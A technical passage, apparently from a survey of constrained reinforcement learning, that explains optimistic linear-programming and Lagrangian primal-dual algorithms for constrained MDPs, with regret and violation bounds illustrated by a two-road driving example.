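The remedy is another change of variables. Let $q_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$, taking action $a$ and moving to $s'$. It equals $q_h(s,a)\,P'_h(s' \mid s,a)$, so a single unknown now stands for the troublesome product. In reward-maximising form, the extended linear program of Efroni and colleagues is:

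$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a,s'} q_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde r_h(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a,s'} q_h(s,a,s')\,\tilde c_h(s,a) \le \alpha && \text{(cost)}\\
& \sum_{a,s'} q_1(s,a,s') = 1 \text{ if } s = s_1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise} && \text{(start)}\\
& \sum_{a,s'} q_h(s,a,s') = \sum_{s',a'} q_{h-1}(s',a',s) \quad \text{for } h \ge 2 && \text{(flow)}\\
& q_h(s,a,s') \le \big(\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) + \beta_h(s,a,s')\big)\sum_{y} q_h(s,a,y) && \text{(upper margin)}\\
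& q_h(s,a,s') \ge \big(\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - \beta_h(s,a,s')\big)\sum_{y} q_h(s,a,y) && \text{(lower margin)}\\
& q_h(s,a,s') \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The cost, start and flow constraints serve the same purpose as before, but the flow constraint no longer contains the dynamics because the next state is now part of the variable. The two margin constraints restrict the dynamics instead. The sum $\sum_y q_h(s,a,y)$ is the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$ at step $h$, and the fraction of it that goes to $s'$ must lie within the margin around the observed frequency. Both constraints are linear in $q$ because $\hat P$ and $\beta$ are numbers computed from data.

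Division recovers the policy and the dynamics that the program chose:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{s'} q_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_{b,s'} q_h(s,b,s')}, \qquad \tilde P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{q_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_{y} q_h(s,a,y)} .$$

On the two roads, let $u$ be the probability of taking the shortcut and ending up in the hazard state, and $w$ the probability of taking it and ending up in the clear state. The margin constraints are $0.15(u+w) \le u \le 0.25(u+w)$, and the cost constraint is $u \le 0.1$. The solution is $u = 0.1$ and $w = 0.567$, which gives a shortcut rate of $u + w = 0.667$ and a chosen hazard probability of $0.1/0.667 = 0.15$.

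The program is linear only if the chosen dynamics can differ from one step to the next. In many problems the true dynamics are the same at every step, and ideally the program would enforce this. But Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, note that enforcing it makes the set of valid $q$ non-convex, so they let the chosen dynamics vary by step even though the true dynamics are fixed.

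The pessimistic estimate has no such convenient program. Backward induction can find the worst plausible dynamics for one policy, but a search over policies must find one that satisfies the budget under infinitely many plausible dynamics, and a policy's occupancy measure differs under each.

### OptCMDP

The algorithm that Efroni and colleagues build on this program is OptCMDP, an adaptation of the unconstrained algorithm UCRL2. In each episode it goes through the following steps:

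1. Compute the frequencies $\hat P$ and the average rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. Compute the margins, and with them $\tilde r$, $\tilde c$ and the plausible set $\mathcal{B}$.
3. Solve the extended linear program.
4. Recover the policy by division and run it for one episode.
5. Add the observed transitions, rewards and costs to the record.

As long as the margins hold, the best allowed policy $\pi^*$, paired with the true dynamics, satisfies every constraint in step 3. Step 3 therefore always has a solution, and the program's maximum is at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$, the true value of $\pi^*$.

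### Why the violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$

The two roads show the core of the argument. Let $p^-_k$ be the lowest plausible hazard probability in episode $k$ and $x_k$ the driver's shortcut rate. The plan satisfies $p^-_k x_k \le \alpha$, so the excess is

$$p\,x_k - \alpha \;\le\; (p - p^-_k)\,x_k .$$

The driver exceeds the budget by at most the error in $p$ times the chance of taking the shortcut. But taking the shortcut is also what reduces the error. After $n$ shortcut trips the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the next trip adds about that much to the total. Since

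$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \le 2\sqrt{n},$$

and there are at most $K$ shortcut trips, the total is of order $\sqrt{K}$.

In a general CMDP, split the excess of episode $k$ into two parts:

$$V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha = \big(V_c^{\pi_k} - \tilde V_c^{\pi_k}\big) + \big(\tilde V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha\big),$$

where $\tilde V_c^{\pi_k}$ is the cost that the program expected under its own dynamics and cost estimates. The program kept that cost within the budget, so the second bracket is never positive and the excess is at most the estimation error in the first. By the value difference lemma, this error adds up the transition errors along the policy's path, each multiplied by at most $H$ of future cost. If an action can lead to at most $N$ different states, the main part of the error is, up to logarithmic factors,

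$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h^{\pi_k}(s,a)\; H\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_h(s,a)}} .$$

Now sum over episodes. Each combination of state, action and step contributes at most about $2H\sqrt{N}$ times the square root of its number of visits, as the shortcut did. There are $SAH$ combinations and $HK$ visits to share among them. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are evenly spread, which gives $SAH\sqrt{K/(SA)} = H\sqrt{SAK}$. Multiplying by $H\sqrt{N}$ gives a total of order $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$. (A separate probability bound ensures that actual visits keep pace with expected visits.)

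This argument bounds each episode's excess before summing over episodes, so safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. It therefore gives a bound on positive violation, which the Lagrangian methods in the same paper do not achieve. Similarly, the program's maximum is at least $V_r^{\pi^*}$, so regret is at most the error in the estimated reward of $\pi_k$, even if each episode's regret is clipped at zero.

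For both quantities, Efroni and colleagues state the bound

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{SNH^4K} + (\sqrt{N} + H)H^2SA\big).$$

The main term as printed is missing the factor $A$ that comes from the counting argument. The factor should be there because the lower bound for unconstrained learning, of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, grows with the number of actions, so any achievable rate must too. With $A$ restored and $N$ as large as $S$, the main term is $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$, a crude rate that Liu, Li and Yang later improved.

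### OptCMDP-bonus

The extended program has up to $S^2AH$ variables, and the agent has to solve it again in every episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, that is a million variables, against 10,000 in the ordinary program. OptCMDP-bonus, from the same paper, returns to the smaller size by planning with $\hat P$ alone and moving all the uncertainty into the rewards and costs. It computes a bonus

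$$b_h(s,a) = \beta^c_h(s,a) + H\sum_{s'} \beta_h(s,a,s'),$$

where $\beta^c$ is the margin for the average cost. It adds the bonus to the estimated reward, subtracts it from the estimated cost, solves the ordinary linear program, and runs the resulting policy for one episode.

The factor $H$ makes the bonus large enough to cover the error in expected future cost. If the next-state probabilities are off by $\sum_{s'}\beta_h(s,a,s')$ in total, the expected future cost is off by at most $H$ times that. Subtracting this amount at every step ensures that no policy's estimated cost exceeds its true cost, so every allowed policy stays in the estimated set.

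However, the bonus can allow a larger violation than OptCMDP does. Suppose again that the shortcut leads to the hazard with an estimated probability of 0.2, that the hazard and the clear state each have a margin of 0.05, and that everything else is known. The bonus is $2 \times (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2$, which cancels the shortcut's entire estimated cost. OptCMDP-bonus would then take the shortcut every time and exceed the budget by 0.1, three times as much as OptCMDP.

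The difference arises partly because the bonus is sized for the worst possible effect of an error, whereas the extended program computes the actual effect. The bonus also improves reward and cost separately. If a state has both high reward and high cost, OptCMDP must use one probability of reaching it, which raises or lowers reward and cost together. The bonus raises the reward and lowers the cost at the same time, which no single set of dynamics could do.

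The regret and violation bounds of the two algorithms have the same main term, but the term that does not grow with $K$ is $(\sqrt{N}+H)H^2SA$ for OptCMDP and $S^2H^4A(NH+S)$ for OptCMDP-bonus. In the example with 100 states, with $N = 10$, these are about 1.3 million and 200 billion. An episode can add at most $H = 10$ to the violation, so the total can never exceed $10K$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, OptCMDP's bound improves on this trivial limit only after about 1.2 million episodes, and the bound for OptCMDP-bonus only after about 20 billion. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual violation may be far smaller. At realistic sizes, the bounds are a better guide to how violation grows than to how much to expect.

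Efroni and colleagues trace the larger term to bonuses that add up over an episode. The true cost of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, but the estimate can fall to the order of $-\sqrt{S}H^2$. An unconstrained algorithm avoids this by setting negative estimates to zero at each step of backward induction. Backward induction is not available under a budget, and it is unclear how to impose the same correction on occupancy measures. They leave open whether any efficient algorithm can do so.

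### Faster rates on easier problems

Bounds that grow like $\sqrt{K}$ describe the hardest problem of a given size. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, look for better rates on individual problems. Their main setting has discounted rewards and a simulator that can sample any state and action. Their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of the budget, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in worst-case results.

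The method uses the corners of the linear program instead of optimism. On the two roads, the allowed rates run from 0 to 0.5, so the corners are 0 and 0.5. The method first uses samples to identify which entries of $q$ are non-zero and which constraints hold with equality at an optimal corner. This is easier when the gap $\Delta$ between the best corner and the others is larger. It then repeatedly solves the few equations that define that corner, each time adjusting the budget for what earlier samples have used, and averages the solutions.

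That rate can only be an average over the sampled data. In the two-road example, if a policy were reliably within $\varepsilon$ on both reward and cost, we could infer $p$ from it to within order $\varepsilon$, but estimating a probability that precisely takes at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ trips.

The new bound also scales worse with problem size. Without constraints, it grows as $S^4$, while the best worst-case bound grows as $S$. Ignoring logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)\Delta/S^3$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With 100 states, $\varepsilon$ must be less than one millionth of $(1-\gamma)\Delta$.

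### Problems that never reset

Some systems, such as the wireless sensor with a limit on average power, run indefinitely rather than in episodes. Their performance is judged by long-run average reward and cost per step, and regret and violation after $T$ steps are measured against those averages.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, by Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), presents an optimistic algorithm for this setting, C-UCRL. It assumes an ergodic process, in which every policy keeps returning to every state and settles into a fixed long-run pattern. Its confidence set limits the total error of each transition distribution instead of the error of each entry:

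$$\sum_{s'} \big|P'(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At)}{\max\{1,\,n(s,a)\}}} .$$

The state distribution takes time to settle after each policy change, so the algorithm changes policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which happens at most about $SA\log T$ times.

C-UCRL uses optimistic estimates of the dynamics but lowers the budget by $\epsilon_t = \kappa\sqrt{\ln t / t}$, where $\kappa$ is a chosen constant. The lower budget creates slack later that offsets the early overruns caused by optimism. With high probability, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its net violation is zero, though it may still exceed the limit for some stretches of time.

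Lowering the budget reduces reward by at most $2\epsilon_t/\zeta$ per step. A mixture of the optimal policy's occupancy measure and the safest policy's, with weight $\epsilon_t/\zeta$ on the safest, meets the lower budget. Its reward is lower than the optimal policy's by only $\epsilon_t/\zeta$ times the difference between the two policies' rewards.

The lower budget also means that the program is guaranteed to have a solution only once $\epsilon_t$ is below the Slater margin. With a margin of 0.1 and $\kappa = 10$, this takes about 117,000 steps. The theorem requires $\kappa$ to be at least of order $T_M S\sqrt{A}$, where $T_M$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, so the agent needs some idea of $T_M$ in advance.

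Aggarwal and colleagues describe posterior sampling as an alternative. The agent draws one set of dynamics at random from its current beliefs, instead of searching the whole plausible set, and solves the ordinary linear program with the lowered budget. This takes less computation, and they argue that it also wastes less data than optimism over a loose confidence set.

The main theoretical difficulty in this setting is bounding the effect of a transition error. With episodes, the future reward after any step is at most $H$. Without them, the corresponding quantity is the span, the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states. In unconstrained problems, a policy that is optimal from every state would move from a bad state to a good one, which limits the span under the optimistic dynamics. In constrained problems, that move may exceed the budget. According to Chen and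 colleagues, the unconstrained argument fails here, and two 2021 papers by Agarwal and others contain an error because they bypassed this difficulty. C-UCRL comes from 2022 papers by Agarwal and others, so its treatment of the span is the step that most needs checking.

Chen and colleagues also drop the assumption of ergodicity and require only that the process be weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Their algorithm cuts the $T$ steps into artificial episodes of length $H$ and solves an extended linear program for each, with a slightly loosened budget. Each cut adds a roughly fixed loss, for a total of order $T/H$. The estimation error is of order $\sqrt{S^2AHT}$, which grows with $H$. The two balance when $H = (T/S^2A)^{1/3}$, and regret and net violation are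 then both of order $T^{2/3}$.

Adding constraints that cap the span improves both rates to $\sqrt{T}$, but the resulting program is non-convex and they know of no efficient way to solve it. For ergodic problems, they obtain $\sqrt{T}$ regret and a constant net violation by avoiding optimistic planning. Their method instead improves the policy in small steps and penalizes the agent for each unit of cost.

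## Can the constraint be folded into the reward?

OptCMDP has to solve a linear program with up to $S^2AH$ variables in every episode, because a budget rules out backward induction. A simpler approach is to replace the budget with a penalty for each unit of cost and let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the reward minus the penalties. Most practical methods start from this idea, but no fixed penalty works in general, and methods that adjust the penalty as they learn tend to swing between safe and unsafe policies.

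### Putting a price on cost

Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the price, or Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian is the reward minus the charge for exceeding the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi} - \alpha\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\alpha$ is constant, so maximising $L$ over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, which backward induction can do.

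The constrained problem is the same as $\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda)$. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ drives $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy stays within the budget, $L$ is minimized at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $V_r^{\pi}$. Maximizing over $\pi$ therefore gives the best policy that stays within the budget.

Strong duality means that the order of the two players does not matter:

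$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, credit this result to Altman's book and to later work by Paternain and others. It is not obvious, because value is not a concave function of the policy. But it follows from a picture. Plot each policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Occupancy measures form a convex set, and cost and reward are linear in them, so the points form a convex set too. Its upper edge, the best reward $v(b)$ available at each budget $b$, is a concave curve. If the Slater margin is positive, the curve extends to the left of $\alpha$, and some line with a finite slope $\lambda^*$ touches it at $\alpha$ and lies above it everywhere else.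 Every policy is on or below that line:

$$V_r^{\pi} \;\le\; V_r^{\pi^*} + \lambda^*\big(V_c^{\pi} - \alpha\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*) \le V_r^{\pi^*}$ for every policy $\pi$, so with the multiplier set to $\lambda^*$, violating the constraint cannot raise a policy's penalized reward above $V_r^{\pi^*}$.

The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is thus the slope of the curve, the extra reward per unit of added budget. In the two-road example, a budget $b$ below 0.2 allows a shortcut rate of $b/0.2$, so $v(b) = 5b$ and $\lambda^* = 5$. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best reward from 0.50 to 0.55.

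The same inequality limits how high the price can be. Applied to the safest policy, whose cost is $\alpha - \zeta$, it gives

$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\text{safest}}}{\zeta} \;\le\; \frac{H}{\zeta}.$$

For the two roads, the first bound is $(0.5 - 0)/0.1 = 5$, which equals the multiplier exactly. In the variant where the slow road has a hazard probability of 0.08, the margin is 0.02 and the multiplier rises to 8.3. The cruder bound $H/\zeta$, which an agent can compute without knowing any rewards, gives 20 in the original case and 100 in the variant. Ding and colleagues prove the first bound for any policy strictly below the budget, with that policy's margin in the denominator.

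### Why no fixed price works

Suppose the driver knows the right multiplier $\lambda$ and maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The shortcut is then worth $1 - 0.2\lambda$ and the slow road is worth 0.

| Price | Value of the shortcut after the charge | What the driver does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | Always takes the shortcut | 0.2 |
| 4.9 | 0.02 | Always takes the shortcut | 0.2 |
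| 5 | 0 | Anything | 0 to 0.2 |
| 5.1 | −0.02 | Never takes the shortcut | 0 |
| 6 | −0.2 | Never takes the shortcut | 0 |

No penalty makes the fair coin the only optimal policy. If the penalty is below 5, the driver uses twice the budget. If it is above 5, the driver uses none of the budget and earns no reward. At exactly 5, the fair coin is optimal, but so is every other policy, including the unsafe ones.

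*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right penalty weight $\lambda$ is enough the scalarization fallacy. Fixing $\lambda$ gives an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, so solving it may well return the wrong policy for the constrained problem. The essay compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, but only the equal mixture leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. On the two roads, a driver who never takes the shortcut has $L = 0.1\lambda$, which an opponent can cut to 0 by setting $\lambda = 0$. A driver who always takes it has $L = 1 - 0.1\lambda$, which an opponent can make as low as they like by raising $\lambda$. A driver who flips a fair coin has $L = 0.5$ for any $\lambda$.

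The Lagrange multiplier is 5 whether the budget is 0.02 or 0.18, although the best shortcut rates are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. It identifies which two deterministic policies to mix, but the agent also needs the budget and the two policies' costs to find the proportions.

A fixed penalty weight can work if the best allowed policy happens to be deterministic. With a budget of 0.25, for instance, the driver should always take the shortcut, and any weight below 5 produces that policy. In a problem with many deterministic policies, a slightly wrong weight may also lead to a policy that is only slightly over or under the budget. But the designer can't count on either condition.

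Unknown dynamics make matters worse, because the right penalty per unit of cost on the two roads is $1/p$. Suppose the driver overestimates the hazard probability as 0.22, sets the penalty at $1/0.22 = 4.55$, and then learns by trial and error which road is better under that penalty. At the true probability of 0.2, the shortcut is worth $1 - 0.2 \times 4.55 = 0.09$, so the driver always takes it and incurs double the budgeted cost. An underestimate of 0.18 gives a penalty of 5.56, and the driver never takes it. Overestimating the danger therefore makes the driver less cautious, whereas putting the same estimate into the linear program makes the driver more cautious. The penalty falls because a higher hazard probability means less reward per unit of cost.

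### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that were true of staying within a budget, constrained methods would be convenient but not necessary.

Folding the constraint into the reward fails in the two-road example for every possible reward, not only for reward minus a penalty. Any reward attached to the states and actions gives the shortcut some expected total $R_1$ and the slow road some expected total $R_2$. A driver with shortcut rate $x$ earns $xR_1 + (1-x)R_2$, which is largest at $x = 1$ or $x = 0$, or is the same for all $x$. The essay makes the general claim that CMDPs cannot be rewritten as MDPs with the same states and actions, and it concludes that the hypothesis is limiting unless the problem has no value constraints.

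The driver's preferences also conflict with any single reward. Under the budget, the driver ranks a fair coin toss between the two roads first, the slow road second, and the shortcut last, because always taking the shortcut breaks the budget. But the average score of a coin toss between two policies lies between their two scores, so a single reward that ranks the slow road above the shortcut must also rank it above any coin toss between them.

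Other researchers have asked more generally which goals a reward can express, a question that matters in practice for budgets, among other cases. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give procedures that determine when no suitable reward function exists for a task. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, try to state exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold.

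The essay concludes, more hopefully, that algorithms for ordinary MDPs can still do most of the learning inside a loop that keeps adjusting the constraint's weight in the reward.

### Letting the price adjust

The loop, with the dynamics known, goes as follows:

1. At the current price $\lambda_k$, find or improve a policy for the ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda_k c$.
2. Compute the policy's expected cost.
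3. Raise the price if the cost is over the budget, and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha)\big]_+ .$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changes. In step 1, a dual method solves the MDP completely, while a primal-dual method only improves the previous policy a little. The partial improvement takes less computation and suits neural network policies.

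A short calculation shows what the loop guarantees. The new price is at least $\lambda_k + \eta(V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha)$, because clipping at zero can only raise it. Starting from $\lambda_1 = 0$ and adding up over $K$ episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

If the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded and $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, net violation is of order $\sqrt{K}$. But the terms in the sum on the left can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. The multiplier depends only on the running total, so the argument does not bound positive violation.

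In the two-road example, the loop can produce the alternating driver, whose net violation was 0 and positive violation was 50 over 1,000 episodes. Suppose the driver solves the MDP completely, $\eta = 1$ and the price starts at 4.95. The shortcut is slightly worth taking, so the driver takes it and spends 0.2, and the price rises to 5.05. The shortcut is then no longer quite worth taking, so the driver goes slowly, the price falls back to 4.95 and the cycle repeats.

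A smaller step size brings the price closer to 5, but the driver still jumps between the two extremes, because no price makes a policy in between the only best response. A smaller step size also slows the start. From a price of zero, the driver takes the shortcut 50 times in a row before the price reaches 5 if $\eta = 1$, and 500 times if $\eta = 0.1$.

Changing the policy gradually does not remove the problem either. A common rule multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's value at the current price. At a shortcut rate of 0.5 the cost is exactly right, but if the price is below 5 at that moment the driver keeps moving towards the shortcut, like a pendulum passing its lowest point. The price then rises, and it goes on rising until the rate is back at 0.5, by which time it is well above 5 and pushes the rate too far down. For very small steps of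 equal size, the quantity

$$(\lambda - 5)^2 - \ln\big(x(1-x)\big)$$

stays constant, so the driver circles the solution without getting any closer. Starting from a fair coin and a price of zero, the price swings between 0 and 10, and the shortcut rate swings between almost 0 and almost 1.

The average over many episodes is still right, which is enough if the agent trains in a simulator and afterwards runs one of the $K$ policies at random. Ding and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a primal-dual method in discounted problems. When the values are known exactly, the average reward shortfall and the average violation both shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states. When the agent has to estimate the values from sampled trajectories, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories to bring both averages within $\varepsilon$ of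 zero.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests making the Lagrange multiplier adapt much faster than the policy. The multiplier then always reflects the policy's current constraint cost, and the policy can move slowly towards the boundary. In the essay's simulation of a one-state problem with two actions, the policy converges when its step sizes shrink like $1/k$ and the multiplier's shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$. With the speeds swapped, the multiplier converges but the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. According to the essay, nearly all two-speed methods for CMDPs at the time (2020) adapted the policy faster. The essay doesn't give a complete proof for its proposal, and slow convergence and early oscillations remain a concern.

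### Two optimistic versions

When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to estimate a policy's value and its cost. Efroni and colleagues combine the loop with optimism in two algorithms.

OptDual-CMDP keeps the plausible set $\mathcal{B}$ and the favourable estimates $\tilde r$ and $\tilde c$ from OptCMDP. In each episode it chooses a policy and plausible dynamics together by working backwards from the last step:

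$$Q_h(s,a) = \tilde r_h(s,a) - \lambda_k \tilde c_h(s,a) + \max_{P' \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{s'} P'_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a').$$

This is backward induction that also chooses the most favourable distribution of next states. It is valid because a penalty weighted by the Lagrange multiplier has replaced the budget, so the best continuation from a state no longer depends on what happens elsewhere. The algorithm then updates the multiplier using the policy's optimistic cost, runs the policy for one episode and records the data.

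OptPrimalDual-CMDP saves more computation. It only evaluates the current policy, using the observed frequencies $\hat P$ and the bonuses from OptCMDP-bonus, and then adjusts each action's probability by the exponential rule above. Because it evaluates a fixed policy step by step, it can stop estimated costs from falling below zero, which OptCMDP-bonus could not do. With this correction, the large constant term in OptCMDP-bonus's bounds disappears.

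With one constraint, and writing $\Lambda$ for the first of the two bounds on the price, the leading terms of the guarantees are:

| Algorithm | Regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{SNH^4K} + \Lambda\sqrt{H^2K}$ | $(1+1/\Lambda)\sqrt{SNH^4K}$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | $\sqrt{SNH^4K} + (1+\Lambda)\sqrt{H^4K}$ | $(1+1/\Lambda)\sqrt{SNH^4K} + \sqrt{H^4K}$ |

As with OptCMDP, the printed bounds lack the factor $A$. Both algorithms use $\Lambda$ to set their step sizes, although $\Lambda$ depends on the unknown dynamics.

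OptPrimalDual-CMDP caps the multiplier at $\Lambda$ to keep the values bounded. Efroni and colleagues remark that a higher cap would also work, but the two-road example needs one. There $\Lambda$ is exactly 5, the multiplier at which the driver is indifferent between the roads. The multiplier climbs from zero while the shortcut rate drifts above 0.5. When it reaches the cap, the driver stops changing the rate, and because the multiplier can't rise any further, the driver stays over the budget permanently. The cap therefore has to be higher than the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, and the corresponding lemma of Ding and colleagues requires it to be at least twice $\lambda^*$.

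Both guarantees let errors cancel, so they hold even for a driver who alternates between the roads forever. Efroni and colleagues believe this weakness comes from the convergence guarantees of the underlying optimisation method, not from their analysis of OptDual-CMDP. They left open whether any Lagrangian method could do better. The question mattered because practitioners mostly use Lagrangian methods, while the linear programs had the stronger guarantee.

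### Curving the penalty

Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023 with OptAug-CMDP. It replaces the straight-line charge with one that grows faster as the cost rises, a technique called the augmented Lagrangian method. In each episode it looks for the policy and plausible dynamics that maximise

$$V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(P') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\Big[\lambda_k + \eta\,\big(V_{\tilde c}^{\pi}(P') - \alpha\big)\Big]_+^2 ,$$

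and then makes the expression in the square bracket, clipped at zero, the next price.

In the two-road example, suppose the dynamics are known, $\eta = 1$ and the price starts at 4.95. Under the curved charge, the single best response is a shortcut rate of 0.75, which moves the price to exactly 5. From the next episode on, the best response is 0.5. Total positive violation is 0.05, compared with 50 for the driver who alternates.

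In a general CMDP, OptAug-CMDP has regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt{K}$, but the problem in each episode is harder to solve because a curved objective does not define an MDP. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation, solves the resulting MDP by backward induction, and moves part of the way towards that solution.

It also needs a baseline policy with a known margin $d$ and runs only that policy at first, until the data ensure that it stays strictly within the budget under the dynamics that the planner selects. The required number of episodes is of order

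$$\max\left\{\frac{S^2AH^3}{(1-\nu)\,d},\; \frac{NSAH^4}{(1-\nu)^2 d^2}\right\},$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of the margin to preserve. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, 10 possible next states, a margin of 1 and $\nu = 1/2$, this is about 400 million episodes before constants and logarithms. Like the other worst-case bounds it may be very loose, but it grows with $1/d^2$, so a narrow margin makes the waiting period much longer.

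### Damping the swings

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, keep the cheap primal-dual updates and add friction. They change the Lagrangian to

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The entropy term pays the agent a little for randomising, which gives it a single best response. The other term makes the price leak back towards zero:

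$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\Big\{\lambda_{\max},\,\big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k}-\alpha)\big]_+\Big\}.$$

Both players now converge. This is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policies themselves approach a solution, not just their average. The solution slightly exceeds the budget because the leak removes $\eta\tau\lambda$ from the price in every episode, so the price can stay constant only if the cost is $\tau\lambda$ over budget. On the two roads with $\tau = 0.01$, the driver converges to a shortcut rate of 0.747, with an excess of 0.049. With $\tau = 0.001$, the rate is 0.525 and the excess is 0.005.

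Weaker regularization therefore reduces bias, but the oscillations take longer to die out, shrinking by a factor of $1 - \eta\tau$ per episode. The step size $\eta$ must also be small to limit discretization error. Müller and colleagues balance these effects with $\tau = K^{-1/7}$, a step size of order $K^{-5/7}$ and a Lagrange multiplier cap of order $K^{1/14}$, and obtain regret and positive violation of order $K^{0.93}$. This was the first proof that an efficient primal-dual method can keep both sublinear in an unknown CMDP.

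With an exponent of $13/14$, average violation shrinks like $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. The step size and cap in the theorem depend on the Slater margin, although the paper describes the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the CMDP.

The damped algorithm does better in simulation than the rate suggests. Müller and colleagues generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps. They made its constraint conflict with its reward, because the swings do not appear when a policy can easily satisfy both. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the constraint throughout the run, while the damped version's swings faded. Changing the ordinary algorithm's step size made its swings faster or slower but not smaller. It still had a lower net violation than the damped version, so that measure can be misleading. Müller and colleagues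 tuned the settings for these results by experiment. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

### Choosing the price after the policy

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reaches the rate $\sqrt{K}$ with an algorithm called CPD-PO, which switches the Lagrange multiplier between two values instead of adjusting it gradually. After each episode, CPD-PO estimates the cost of the policy it has just run, erring on the low side. If the estimate is over the budget, the multiplier for that episode is $(H+1)/\zeta$. Otherwise it is zero. CPD-PO then subtracts the cost, weighted by the multiplier, from the reward and passes the result to PO-DB, an existing method for unconstrained MDPs whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, which makes a small change to the policy.

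Consider the score that this rule gives a driver with shortcut rate $x$. Here $H = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, so the high price is 30:

$$L = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 0.5,\\ x - 30\,(0.2x - 0.1) = 3 - 5x & \text{if } x > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The score has a single peak at 0.5. A penalty weight that depends on the policy can produce such a peak, but no fixed weight can.

The peak also prevents errors in different episodes from cancelling. Because $\lambda^*$ is at most $H/\zeta$, a policy that exceeds the budget by $e$ can earn at most $eH/\zeta$ more reward than the best allowed policy. CPD-PO subtracts a penalty of $e(H+1)/\zeta$, so the policy's score is at least $e/\zeta$ below the optimal reward. A policy within the budget has no penalty and can't earn more than the optimal reward, so the shortfall in every episode is zero or more. PO-DB keeps the total shortfall to order $\sqrt{K}$,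 which bounds both regret and positive violation, up to estimation errors that also total order $\sqrt{K}$.

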